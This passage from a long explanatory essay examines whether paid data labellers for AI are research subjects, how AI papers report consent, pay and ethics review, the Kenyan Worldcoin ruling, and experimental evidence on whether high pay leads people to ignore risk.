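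A study with human subjects doesn't always need a full review. A board can exempt harmless studies of adults who agree to take part, for instance if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily reveal who gave them. But the board, not the researchers, has to certify the exemption.

### One contributor, three tasks

Kaushik and colleagues argue that people who label images or text for a training set are working as members of the research team, not as its subjects. They reason that if either a researcher or a hired contributor could do a piece of work, its classification should depend on the work and not on who does it. Researchers often label their own data. For example, one team hired contributors to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did the highlighting itself. The second team's members weren't subjects of their own research, so by this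 reasoning the first team's contributors weren't subjects either. Supplying useful information can't be enough to make someone a subject, because every member of a research team does that.

The argument is less conclusive for preference labels. Ana's choice of the warmer email is information about two emails, and a researcher could also have chosen between them. But if the developer wants to know what people like, a researcher's choice can't replace Ana's, because the label is supposed to record her preference. The symmetry then no longer holds, and the label looks more like an answer in an opinion poll.

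Ethics boards differ on similar cases. Kaushik and colleagues quote the board at Whittier College, which says that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not be human subjects research, since the questions are about things rather than people. Ana, who compares emails, is probably not a subject by that standard. Loyola University's board asks only whether the researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with participants or use identifiable private information, which would make both Ana and the person marking bicycles subjects.

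People who converse with a model may or may not be research subjects. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, researchers hired people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and used the conversations to train safer models. These contributors may not have been subjects, because the researchers wanted to learn about the chatbot. However, the same team also sorted the contributors' own offensive remarks into types, and someone could use such data to study which contributors were good at being offensive, and in what way. In another study, researchers paired people to recommend films to each other and analysed which strategies worked, so the contributors were clearly subjects.

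The purpose of a study can therefore change a contributor's status while she goes on doing the same thing.

| Task | She is probably part of the team if the researchers want to | She is a subject if the researchers want to |
|---|---|---|
| Marking objects in images | train a model to recognise bicycles | find out whether higher pay makes people more accurate |
| Choosing the better answer | improve the model, though boards may disagree | learn how preferences differ between age groups |
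| Conversing with a model | find the model's faults | learn whether the model changes people's opinions |

An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues shows how narrow the difference between research participants and workers can be. One group of contributors read passages and wrote questions about them for 15 cents each. A second group tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, and earned another 15 cents whenever they succeeded. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to see how the set-up affected the writers, which made those writers research subjects. If the team had wanted the questions only as training data, the same people could have been temporary staff doing the same work.

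### Splitting a study in two

Because the test depends on what researchers do with the data, they can avoid review by dividing the work between teams. Kaushik and colleagues describe several large language datasets whose makers hired contributors, trained models on their work and released it with anonymous worker identifiers. This may not have needed review, since the makers didn't analyse the contributors. Another team later used some of the datasets to train models to predict which contributor wrote a given text. That may not have needed review either, since the second team never dealt with the contributors and didn't have their names. A single team doing both would have had to submit the work to a review board.

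Anonymity protects contributors from some later uses of their data, but it doesn't affect how the team that collected the data treated them, and nobody had to review that treatment. Kaushik and colleagues propose that the Common Rule also cover investigators who release information about people they have interacted with. They also suggest that boards review a series of related studies together, because the first change would not cover a team that keeps its data private and submits the collection and the analysis as separate projects. Joint review is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after they have the data.

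### What AI papers report about consent, pay and review

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, checked how often published papers mention these matters. They searched for papers that used new data collected from people on crowdsourcing platforms, then reviewed the results by hand. Their AI sample came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and from Springer's AI journals. For comparison, they used papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and from Springer's psychology journals.

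| Source of papers | Papers | Ethics review | Pay | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% (15) | 24% (35) | 8% (12) |
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% (6) | 10% (13) | 3% (4) |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% (30) | 22% (61) | 11% (29) |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% (28) | 74% (49) | 41% (27) |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% (193) | 65% (173) | 72% (194) |

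Of the 546 AI papers, 51 (about 9%) mention ethics review. If Kaushik and colleagues are right, part of the gap is legitimate, because researchers studied the contributors' behaviour in 95% of the psychology papers, whereas contributors evaluated something such as a model's output in 70% of the NeurIPS and ICLR papers. But Hawkins and Mittelstadt also separately compared the papers that did study behaviour. Review is mentioned in 73% of those psychology papers, against 10 of 22 at NeurIPS, 23 of 95 in the AI journals and none of the nine at ICLR. The numbers are small, but the contributors in these papers were subjects on almost any reading of the test.

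Researchers may have asked for consent without reporting it, so a missing statement doesn't prove that they skipped the step. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist in which it asked authors for the estimated hourly wage, and the share of papers reporting pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year. This suggests that some researchers had been paying people without reporting it. NeurIPS also asked for links to ethics approvals "if applicable", but the share of papers mentioning review rose only from 18% to 19%, possibly because authors decided that the question did not apply to them.

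*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) covers slightly later papers and any original data from people, whether or not they came from a crowdsourcing platform. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a language model read every paper from NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and from AAAI, another large AI conference, from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected data from people. At NeurIPS, 54% of these reported ethics review, 44% consent and 34% payment. At AAAI the figures were 10%, 3% and 20%. Hawkins and Mittelstadt counted different kinds of paper in different ways, so the NeurIPS figures don't show that practice suddenly improved after their audit. Both audits found that practice varies a great deal between conferences.

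These audits cover published research. A company that buys a million preference labels for a commercial chatbot may never write a paper about them, so the audits can't show how often such projects go through review.

### High pay without independent review

Emanuel's defence of high pay assumes that a review board has already found the risks reasonable. Commercial data work may go without this review because the company is not bound by the Common Rule, because the project is meant to improve a product rather than contribute to generalizable knowledge, or because the contributor is supplying information about chatbot answers rather than about herself.

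Without a review board, Emanuel's argument no longer shows that Ana's $60 an hour is harmless, but it doesn't show that the pay is wrong either. His conclusion still holds when she compares polite emails, because the risk is obviously small. The risk of labeling descriptions of abuse is harder to judge, so somebody still has to check it, whatever she earns.

Kaushik and colleagues think that employment and workplace safety rules should protect contributors who are really workers, and they do not want to close this gap by calling every contributor a human subject. This is sensible for someone with an employment contract, but a contractor who can lose her project overnight may get little protection from either set of rules. McKee is more willing to count contributors as participants because this would bring them protection and oversight. Their need for protection is a good reason for oversight,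 but it doesn't turn a label on a photograph into information about the labeller. A law could require an independent check of risky data work without deciding whether the people who do it are participants or workers.

Some organisations have set up review bodies outside the system of official boards. McKee lists an ethics programme at Microsoft Research (started in 2013), a committee at Google DeepMind (2019) and a board at Stanford University (2020). McKee also says that reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome of the research. That standard is hard for a company's own staff to meet when the company wants the data. An internal committee could still stop a plainly unreasonable task, but its approval supports Emanuel's second premise less strongly than approval from a board with nothing to gain.

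### How boards and guidelines treat pay

Ethics review would not necessarily lead to better pay. In a 2012 survey of 610 American research ethics professionals by Emily Largent and colleagues, most respondents took a very broad view of coercion. Most also worried that payment of any amount might influence someone's decision. They were more comfortable with money described as reimbursement or compensation than as an incentive.

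For *What scholars and IRBs talk when they talk about the Belmont principles in crowd work-based research*, Huichuan Xia (2023) interviewed 32 American researchers and ethics board staff about studies that use online workers. One difficulty Xia found is that boards' usual ideas of benefit and risk fit these workers badly. The workers hope to earn money, which boards don't normally count as a benefit of research. They may also lose their reputation on the platform, for instance when a researcher rejects their work, and a board used to thinking about side effects can easily miss this.

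Written guidance differs mainly in whether it is meant to prevent overpayment, underpayment or both. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), in its 2016 guidelines for health research, accepts reasonable compensation for time and inconvenience, but not payment so large that people take part against their better judgment. It also says that pay should not rise with risk. Under that rule, the platform could not justify Ana's extra $45 an hour as hazard pay, though employers commonly pay more for dangerous work. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research with people, recommended in 2019 that review boards distinguish reimbursement, compensation and incentives, and consider whether payment is too low as well as too high.

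The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaigning groups, starts from labour standards, where the main danger is underpayment. In its guidelines, it asks companies that buy data work to pay at least a local living wage, try out a task before launching it, and give workers clear instructions and a way to ask questions.

McKee draws on both traditions. McKee says researchers should consider paying a living wage instead of the legal minimum, offer extra pay for sessions that overrun, and pay people who withdraw for the time they have spent. Researchers should also avoid undue influence, which McKee describes as excessive compensation, typically for studies that may conflict with participants' interests. McKee does not say when compensation becomes excessive, or what to do if a living wage is itself more than a poor contributor can refuse. McKee's definition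 of coercion is wider than Wertheimer and Miller's and includes threats to withhold a benefit. Under this definition, a platform that threatened to send Ana no more work might be coercing her even if it had never promised her any.

### The Worldcoin judgment

In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court of Kenya considered what happens to consent when a technology company pays poor people for data. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled on Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and digital identity project whose operators scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb and gave them cryptocurrency tokens in return. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

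The judge did not put a value on the tokens. The organisations that brought the case said the tokens were worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $50. The data protection commissioner, who supported their case, said each person was offered 25 tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $45. The commissioner also said the consent form used a single agreement to cover several uses of the scans, including training AI models. The companies replied that people took part voluntarily, knew what they were agreeing to, and received no conventional currency for their personal data.

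Kenya's Data Protection Act requires consent to be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed. Justice Aburili found that the consent was not free, specific or informed. The companies had disclosed too little about what they would do with the scans, and one consent could not cover an indefinite range of uses. The companies' agents had often installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf. Even people who understood the offer might not have grasped the long-term risks of giving away biometric data, and she saw no evidence that the companies had dealt with this.

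Her reasoning about the money is less careful. She wrote that the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive, especially for vulnerable people" who did not know their privacy rights. She concluded that consent was not free, because people might have felt they had to agree to get the reward. Taken literally, this would invalidate every employment contract, since people generally have to agree to a job to be paid for it. Most of Largent's respondents held a similar view of coercion. In this part of the judgment she also cites no evidence of how anyone who was scanned had weighed the offer, and the organisations suing could not have been scanned themselves.

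Elsewhere she ties the objection to ignorance, writing that incentives can compromise consent if a company uses them without adequate transparency, and that the companies had lured "desperate and poor Kenyans" to get around the purpose of the law. This is a better argument, because someone who doesn't know what an iris scan can reveal, or that it will go to a server in Germany, cannot judge whether $50 is a good price for it. But it doesn't settle whether a well-informed person could validly accept the tokens.

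The companies would have lost even if they had paid nothing. The judge also found that they had

- begun collecting data before they had validly registered to do so;
- failed to carry out the required assessment of the risks to privacy, although they said they had submitted one;
- carried on after the commissioner told them to restrict their processing;
- sent data abroad without showing that it would be adequately protected;
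- used the Orb without the approval that communications equipment needs.

She quashed the decision to collect the data and ordered the companies to destroy it within seven days under the commissioner's supervision. She also prohibited them and their agents from collecting or processing such data in Kenya without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained "through inducement of a cryptocurrency". The order lists these as alternatives, so an adequate assessment alone would not allow the companies to offer tokens again. She refused to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, noting that the commissioner was already working towards legislation.

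Nation's newspaper article *Worldcoin* reports that Kenyan officials travelled to Germany in November 2025 to supervise the deletion. It describes the deletion as the end of the legal battle and mentions no appeal. The commissioner confirmed the deletion in a public notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The Katiba Institute, which led the case, welcomed the deletion as a message to those who treat Africans as an "extractable data source".

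### Why the ruling does not settle paid labelling

The case concerned consent to the processing of personal data. Nation also writes that the ruling establishes a legal principle by rejecting "paid consent", which goes too far if it suggests that Kenyans can't validly agree to label data for money. An iris scan is information about the person scanned, while a label saying that a photograph contains a bicycle isn't about the person who wrote it. The distinction that Kaushik and colleagues draw under American research rules also matters here, although Kenyan law may draw the line elsewhere. For example, a preference label stored with a contributor's name might count as personal data.

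Even then, the platform might not need the kind of consent that failed in the Worldcoin case. The Act also allows a company to process personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract, and paying an annotator requires her bank details. The commissioner rejected this argument when the Worldcoin companies made it. But an annotator's wage is normal payment for hours of work, whereas the people who queued for the Orb did no comparable work and handed over biometric data that they cannot change if it is misused.

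The ruling is much more relevant to AI data work when the training material is the contributor's own body or voice. For example, a developer might pay Kenyans to record their speech, or to film their hands and faces as they do household chores. If the developer relied on their consent, it would have to name each use of the recordings separately and explain the risks in terms they could understand. The payment could also call that consent into question, because the judge thought about $50 in tokens might be irresistible.

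## Experiments on whether money makes people ignore risk

The Worldcoin judgment cited no evidence of how people weigh money against risk. Researchers have collected such evidence elsewhere, mostly from patients, students and members of online panels. The researchers vary the payment and the risk separately and record who agrees to take part.

### The interaction test

*Do Incentives Exert Undue Influence on Survey Participation?* (Singer and Couper, 2008) examines whether money makes risk less of a deterrent. Showing that more people join a risky study when it pays more is not enough, because higher pay also draws more people to a safe one. Suppose a platform offers harmless texts to 100 people like Ana and descriptions of abuse to another 100, and does this at two rates of pay.

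| Hourly pay | Accept harmless texts | Accept disturbing texts | Deterred by the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| $60, if pay and risk work separately | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| $60, if pay weakens the deterrent | 70 | 65 | 5 |

In the middle row, higher pay attracts 20 more people to each task, and the disturbing content puts off as many as before. In the bottom row, the content puts off hardly anyone. The bottom row shows a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the content) depends on the level of another (the pay). Singer and Couper hold that an incentive exerts undue influence only if this interaction is statistically significant.

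They also state their criterion in words, as whether incentives lead people to take risks they would not accept without the money. Taken literally, this would make the middle row a problem too, since 20 people there read about abuse only because of the higher wage. The statistical test is more lenient, which is reasonable because most people with dangerous jobs wouldn't do them for nothing.

The test is still an imperfect guide to anyone's state of mind. The bottom row could occur without anyone's judgment being impaired if $60 is enough to compensate nearly everyone for the unpleasantness. The result can also depend on whether acceptance of the two kinds of text is compared as a difference or a ratio. If higher pay doubled acceptance of the harmless texts from 40 to 80 and of the disturbing ones from 20 to 40, the difference would double, but people would still be half as likely to accept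 the disturbing texts.

### Ten dollars or fifty for a survey

Singer and Couper sent 217,542 invitations to members of an online panel, and 6,400 people completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 2.9%. Each respondent read eight invitations to imaginary surveys and rated how willing they would be to take part. The imaginary surveys took 20 minutes, paid $10 or $50, and were about sexual behaviour, personal finances, work or leisure. Some invitations said that the chance of someone connecting the respondent's name with their answers was zero, one in a million or one in ten, and others did not mention it.

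The researchers also specified the harm. For the survey on sexual behaviour, respondents had to imagine that they had cheated on their partner, who might leave them after finding out. For the survey on work, the worst outcome was more junk mail.

Leaving out the terms for topic and other features of the invitations, the estimates from all eight amount to

willingness = baseline + 0.29 × H − 0.51 × R − 0.12 × H × R

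where H is 1 if the survey pays $50 and 0 if it pays $10, and R is 1 if the risk of disclosure is one in ten and 0 if there is none. With no risk, the extra $40 adds 0.29 points to willingness. With a one-in-ten risk it adds 0.29 − 0.12 = 0.17. Equivalently, the risk lowers willingness by 0.51 points at $10 and by 0.63 at $50. If anything, then, the risk deterred people slightly more when the pay was higher, which is the opposite of undue influence. The interaction between pay and risk was not significant (p = 0.34).

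The study was large enough for its null result to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the last coefficient runs from about −0.27 to +0.03, and even at the upper end, the extra $40 would have cancelled less than a tenth of the deterrent effect of risk.

But Ana sees one offer rather than eight, and the evidence about single offers is much weaker. In people's ratings of the first invitation they read, the risk lowered willingness by 0.70 points at $10 and by 0.51 at $50. That difference was not significant either, but its confidence interval includes the possibility that the extra money cancelled the deterrent completely. Singer and Couper expect an interaction to be easier to find when people can compare several offers. But comparison could also hide an interaction, because someone who has just read about a survey with no risk is more likely to notice a one-in-ten risk in the next.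 The analysis also included only the 4,603 respondents who said they had noticed differences between the invitations, which may have excluded the people most likely to overlook a risk.

The money was also not very tempting. Asking about sex or finances instead of work or leisure lowered willingness by 3.1 points, more than ten times as much as the extra $40 raised it.

Singer and Couper found no sign that people with household incomes below $25,000 were more willing than others to accept greater risk for more money. They caution that their offers were hypothetical, that everyone in the study had already agreed to answer a questionnaire, and that the result might not hold for "professional participants" who volunteer repeatedly for the pay. A contributor who earns a living from several data platforms probably has more in common with these professionals than with someone who occasionally answers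 a survey.

Two earlier studies, both published in 2004, had the same result in a medical setting. Scott Halpern and colleagues described an imaginary trial of a drug for high blood pressure, varying the payment and either the side effects or the size of the control group. Bentley and Thacker gave pharmacy students descriptions of studies with different risks and payments. In both, higher pay made people more willing to take part and higher risk made them less willing, and higher pay did not significantly change the effect of risk.

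### High pay as a warning

Large payments may even draw attention to danger. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) describes three experiments on how payment affects people's interest in potentially risky research and their perception of it. According to Washington University in St. Louis' summary, *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels*, higher pay made people keener to join, but it also made them judge otherwise identical studies to be riskier and spend longer looking at information about the risks.

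George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, also concluded that "people assume that studies that don't pay much aren't risky". This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect contributors by keeping pay low. If the platform offers Ana $3 an hour to read about abuse, she may assume from the low wage that the work carries little risk.

Later studies suggest that the effect is real but inconsistent. Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, asked 483 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine a trial of an Ebola vaccine in 1,000 women. When the trial paid $10,000, respondents expected an average of 237 women to suffer side effects, compared with 170 when it paid $500. These averages exclude the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates, as planned in advance. With all estimates included, there was no clear evidence of a difference. Many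 respondents had entered 0 or 1,000, and the researchers suspect that they were not taking the task seriously, so the finding depends on which paid answers are treated as valid.

Hoffart and Scheibehenne also suggest that Bentley and Thacker found no link between pay and perceived risk because their measure combined five questions about how likely and how severe the harms were. Cryder and colleagues instead asked one general question about how risky a study was.

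Leuker, Samartzidis and colleagues (*When money talks*, 2020) found in a similar survey of 1,428 people that 27% took a £10,000 payment as a sign of the dangers of a vaccine trial. The same people tended to worry that the offer was too profitable to turn down. However, respondents were playing the part of an ethics board, and people may be more suspicious of an offer made to others than of one made to themselves.

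Some evidence also comes from likely participants. In *Attitudes Toward Payment for Research Participation*, a survey of 292 people with HIV, respondents associated higher payment with higher risk. In *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, an interview study of healthy volunteers, Harry said that, as a rule of thumb, he would ask himself why a study paid $10,000. Sherrie reasoned the same way about a $4,000 study whose possible side effects included cancer and strokes, but she had joined it anyway.

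High pay is not a very accurate sign of risk. Researchers are supposed to pay for time and inconvenience, so a long study may pay well without being dangerous. Leuker and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a third of research institutes said they took expected risk into account when setting pay. Pay for AI work is not a much better guide, because rates differ so much between platforms.

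Suspicion of high pay also makes the interaction test harder to interpret. An offer of $60 might make Ana both more wary of a task and more eager to dismiss her worries. If the two effects cancelled out, a researcher would find no interaction and might wrongly conclude that the money had not affected her judgment.

### Real offers to patients

Halpern and colleagues later tested real payments by adding a recruitment experiment to each of two clinical trials. One trial compared ways of helping people with depression to stop smoking, and the other aimed to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly varied how much they offered patients for joining. The team published the results in 2021, and the account below comes from Physician's Weekly.

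| Trial | Joined for nothing | Joined for the smaller payment | Joined for the larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking, 654 patients | 22% | 36% ($200) | 47% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital, 642 patients | 45% | 48% ($100) | 43% ($300) |

Money more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial but had no significant effect in the walking trial. To look for undue inducement, the researchers asked patients how risky they thought the trial was and tested whether perceived risk affected enrolment less when the offer was larger. To look for unjust inducement, they tested whether larger offers appealed more to poorer patients.

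They used a noninferiority test, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the payments are harmless. It assumes a harmful interaction of at least a certain size, called the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data are precise enough. An ordinary test assumes no interaction, so a small or sloppy study can easily seem reassuring.

Halpern and colleagues set the margin at an odds ratio of 2.0. Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example. Without payment, 40% of patients who see little risk enrol, compared with 25% of those who see a high risk. The odds of enrolling are 0.67 (40 to 60) and 0.33 (25 to 75), so a high perceived risk halves the odds. With payment, 40% of both groups enrol, so perceived risk no longer changes the odds. Payment has doubled the odds ratio from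 0.5 to 1, so the interaction is exactly 2.0.

In the real trials, the upper confidence limits for undue inducement were 1.15 for the smoking trial and 0.99 for the walking trial. For unjust inducement they were 1.21 and 1.26. All four are below 2.0, and Halpern and colleagues concluded that regulators should relax restrictions on incentives for joining low-risk trials.

Ngo and colleagues welcome the data but object that choosing the margin is an ethical judgment, not a statistical one. If 26% of the worried patients in their example had enrolled without payment, instead of 25%, the interaction would have been 1.9 and the payment would have counted as acceptable. Halpern's team, which had no evidence to guide its choice, later calculated that its conclusion about undue inducement would also have held with margins as low as 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial. These margins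 are higher than the confidence limits suggest, since a limit of 1.15 should pass a margin of 1.2, but it is safer to rely on these higher figures. Even a margin of 1.6 would allow a payment that cancelled out a fall in enrolment from 40% to 30%.

They also object to the definition of undue inducement. Many ethicists think an inducement is undue if it distorts people's perception of risk, but Halpern and colleagues tested whether it changes how much perceived risk affects the decision. If $500 led a patient to see a dangerous trial as safe, her decision to join would be consistent with her perception, and the test would miss the problem. Halpern's team checked for this separately and found that larger payments had no significant effect on how risky patients thought the trial was, how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form, or how well they understood it. This partly answers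 the objection, but the team used ordinary significance tests for these outcomes, which provide weaker evidence that an effect is absent.

Asked about the criticisms, Halpern told MDedge that "an ounce of data is worth a pound of conjecture". Most of the trials' evidence on undue inducement comes from the smoking trial, where nearly half the patients saw some risk. In the walking trial, fewer than one in ten did, and the money didn't persuade people to join, so it had little opportunity to overcome their fears.

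The result on income gives some support to the view that higher pay does not shift the burden of research onto the poor. *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* (Benson, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a new analysis of the two trials, in which payments were associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and White patients. The paper presents this as progress because trials work better when participants resemble the patients who will receive the treatment. An ethicist worried about unjust inducement would also ask whether the additional Black participants were mostly poor.

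### Eating insects for $30

Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, separates two claims that are usually made together. The first is that high pay makes people gather information in a biased way. The second, which is the only one that would justify capping pay, is that this bias harms them so much that an activity acceptable at low pay becomes unacceptable at high pay.

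In the first of two experiments, 671 American undergraduates were offered either $3 or $30 to eat insects, including mealworms, mole crickets and silkworm pupae. They all knew both amounts and that theirs had been chosen at random, so the larger sum couldn't serve as a warning. Before deciding, 400 of them chose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. Of those offered $3, 81% chose the encouraging video, compared with 89% of those offered $30, as the first claim predicts.

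Ambuehl also tested whether the videos mattered. Among students who could choose a video, the higher offer raised the share willing to eat the insects from 38% to 71%. Among those without videos, the share rose from 36% to 59%. This suggests the videos strengthened the effect of the money, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

After deciding, the students received the insects and had to look at and touch them. They then stated the lowest payment they would accept to eat the insects. A student who had accepted $30 but now wanted at least $45 had made a mistake worth $15. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. This is partly because $30 makes up for more disgust than $3 does.

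The $30 offer might also have influenced the prices that students named afterwards. When Ambuehl replaced those prices with ones from students who had seen no video and had an offer of only $3, higher pay increased the losses as well as the gains. Whether to allow the $30 offer then depends on how much weight the losses deserve. Let G be the total gains, L the total losses, and α a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on losses. The offer does more good than harm if

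(1 − α) × G > α × L, or equivalently α < G / (G + L)

A cap makes sense only if α is high enough to rule out the $30 offer and low enough to permit the $3 offer. Given the students' own prices, no α meets both conditions, because ruling out $30 requires an α of at least 0.915 and permitting $3 requires one of at most 0.183. Someone who objects to the $30 offer must count a lost dollar nearly eleven times as heavily as a gained one, but someone who accepts the $3 offer must count a lost dollar less than a quarter as heavily as a gained one.

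With the replacement prices and a correction for random error, the two thresholds fall to 0.618 and 0. Counting losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains is then enough to rule out the $30 offer. That is a fairly ordinary degree of caution, so a ban on paid insect-eating becomes easier to defend. The result still doesn't support a cap on payment, because anyone who weighs losses that heavily would also have to forbid the $3 offer.

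### Why a sensible person might look for encouragement

In the second experiment, German students could accept a payment of €20, €30, €70 or €80 for taking a 50% risk of losing €100. They first chose one of two computerised advisers. The Bold Advisor recommended every safe gamble, but also half the losing ones. The Cautious Advisor warned against every losing gamble, but also against half the safe ones.

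In the version where participants keep the payment even if they lose the €100, a participant offered €20 stands to gain €20 or lose €80. If she cares only about her average winnings, the Bold Advisor's advice is worthless to her, because the gambles he recommends still have a one-in-three chance of losing, which is too high for such a small gain. The Cautious Advisor recommends only safe gambles, and following his advice earns her €5 on average.

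At €80 she stands to gain €80 or lose only €20. Following the Bold Advisor now earns her €35 on average. The Cautious Advisor doesn't help, because a third of his warnings are false alarms, which makes accepting profitable on average even after a warning. She would do better to ignore him and always accept, which earns €30 on average. She should switch to the Bold Advisor as the pay rises, because missing a good gamble now costs her more than taking a bad one. For the same reason, if Ana's wage went up from $3 to $60, she might sensibly spend less time asking what is wrong with the job and more time finding out whether she could manage it.

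More students chose the Bold Advisor when the pay was higher, about 30% at the two lower payments and 47% at the two higher ones. But they also became too optimistic. Their average estimate of the chance of success should have been 50% whatever the pay, because the advisers' recommendations should have raised estimates in some rounds and lowered them in others. The average was 49% at the lower payments and 57% at the higher ones. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that money distorted people's judgment of a risk.

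To find out how much harm this did, Ambuehl later offered participants the same gambles with the correct odds stated and asked what guaranteed sum they considered as good as each gamble. He counted a decision as a mistake if the participant had accepted a gamble she would now pay to avoid. Slightly under a fifth of decisions were mistakes at low pay and slightly more at high pay, but the gains from good decisions were much larger at high pay.

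The results again did not support a cap, though less decisively than in the insect experiment. When participants kept the payment regardless of the gamble's outcome, the weight on losses had to be at least 0.82 to rule out the highest offer and at most 0.45 to permit the lowest. When losing the gamble also meant losing the payment, the thresholds were 0.61 and 0.39, which did not differ significantly at the 5% level.

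This main version had only 58 participants. Another 348 took part with smaller stakes, and some of them received their payment immediately but faced any loss three months later. People who label disturbing texts may similarly be paid before they start having nightmares. The delay did not make a cap worthwhile either, but the most these participants could lose was €6.

### Who joins when the pay goes up

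Higher pay can also change who takes part. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) offered 584 students in Cologne €2, €6 or €10 to take a gamble with an even chance of losing €12. The students could find out whether they would lose by checking a list of sums such as 23 + 45 = 68. A list of 60, for example, had 35 correct sums if the gamble was safe and 25 if it wasn't. The students had no time limit but had to keep count in their heads.

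Raising the payment from €2 to €10 had a much larger effect when the facts were harder to establish. With a list of 25 sums, it increased the share of students who accepted from 40% to just under 55%. With 100 sums, it increased the share from 15% to more than 60%.

A model of costly information predicts this. Let p_G be the probability that a student accepts a safe gamble and p_B the probability that she accepts a losing one. If the payment is m, she chooses the two to maximise

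½ × p_G × m + ½ × p_B × (m − 12) − λ × c

where c measures how much she has to find out to tell the gambles apart and λ how costly she finds it. If λ is close to zero, she checks until she is almost certain, takes the safe gambles and refuses the others, and a change in the payment makes little difference. If λ is high, she decides while still unsure, and the payment, which she can see at a glance, may settle the matter.

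People differ in λ, so raising the payment changes the mix of participants. Ambuehl and colleagues measured λ by asking students how much they would want to be paid for checking more sums. With the longest lists, students who wanted more than the median made up 37% of those who accepted the gamble at €2 and 53% at €10. In a control condition, the researchers showed everyone a short extract and told them how many of its sums were right, so students could not choose how much to find out. The shift disappeared, which suggests that it was probably not due to some other trait, such as a taste for gambling.

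The less informed students made more mistakes of both kinds. Students with the lowest scores on a reasoning test were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those with the highest to accept a gamble and be disappointed. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to turn down a gamble they should have taken.

The Belmont Report requires both voluntariness and comprehension, and Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that payment can conflict with comprehension. Higher pay attracts more people who struggle to work out the consequences, and it makes each person need less certainty before agreeing. If this carries over to data work, the effect should be strongest on platforms with long contracts, vague job descriptions and projects known only by a code name. Cutting pay would keep away some of the people who understand least, but they would miss good jobs as well as bad ones. A platform could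 instead make the facts easier to find, for instance by showing applicants a fair sample of the material and telling them plainly how long the work is likely to last.

### From patients and students to data workers

This evidence is most relevant to a contributor who compares polite emails. Her risks are no higher than those in the experiments, and it would be surprising if good pay led her to overlook something serious. The evidence is much less informative about people who spend months on violent or abusive material, because no participant who made a real decision in these experiments faced a comparable harm. Halpern and colleagues call for tests in riskier trials.

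The $500 offered in the smoking trial is close to the $600 Ana owes, and it attracted many more patients without making them noticeably less sensitive to risk. But Singer and Couper, like Halpern and colleagues, compared income groups, and a person can have a low income without needing money as desperately as someone facing eviction in two weeks. The Kenyan malaria study, *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, warns that offers may be especially hard to refuse where people have unmet needs. Ngo and colleagues likewise think that payments aimed at the vulnerabilities of the worst-off could be undue, even if $100 to $500 for an American patient probably isn't.

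The experiments also did not test whether people agreed against their will, which is what worries Al and colleagues. Ambuehl's method would not detect this. If Ana had sworn never to moderate abuse again but gave in at $50 an hour, a wage of $60 would count as a gain of $10 an hour, even if she despised herself for taking it. Ambuehl says that future research should look beyond people's welfare to their autonomy and consent. Halpern and colleagues came closest to testing whether people agreed against their will when they asked patients whether they felt coerced. Larger payments made no significant difference to the answers.

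Hoffart and Scheibehenne recruited their respondents from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where data work is common. Ambuehl and colleagues ran two pilot studies there, with results largely similar to those from the students in Cologne. But these people were judging an imaginary vaccine trial or deciding whether to gamble, not choosing a labelling job.

A platform could run the missing experiment fairly easily. When existing evidence doesn't cover a risk or a payment, Singer and Couper recommend that researchers vary both in a pilot study with the people they mean to recruit. A platform could offer harmless and disturbing texts at several fair wages and record who accepts. It could then let people switch tasks without losing pay and see whether those who accepted the highest wage switched soonest. If a university team ran the study, an ethics board might have to approve the wages first.

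## Survey evidence on who signs up for money and whether they tell the truth

Even if a high wage doesn't distort Ana's view of the risks, it may still affect the labels a developer receives, because it changes who applies and gives applicants a reason to misrepresent themselves. Survey researchers have studied both problems for decades, since they also pay strangers for opinions and want those opinions to represent a wider population. If the people who take part think differently from those who don't, a selection effect biases the results.

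### Why money moves some people more than others

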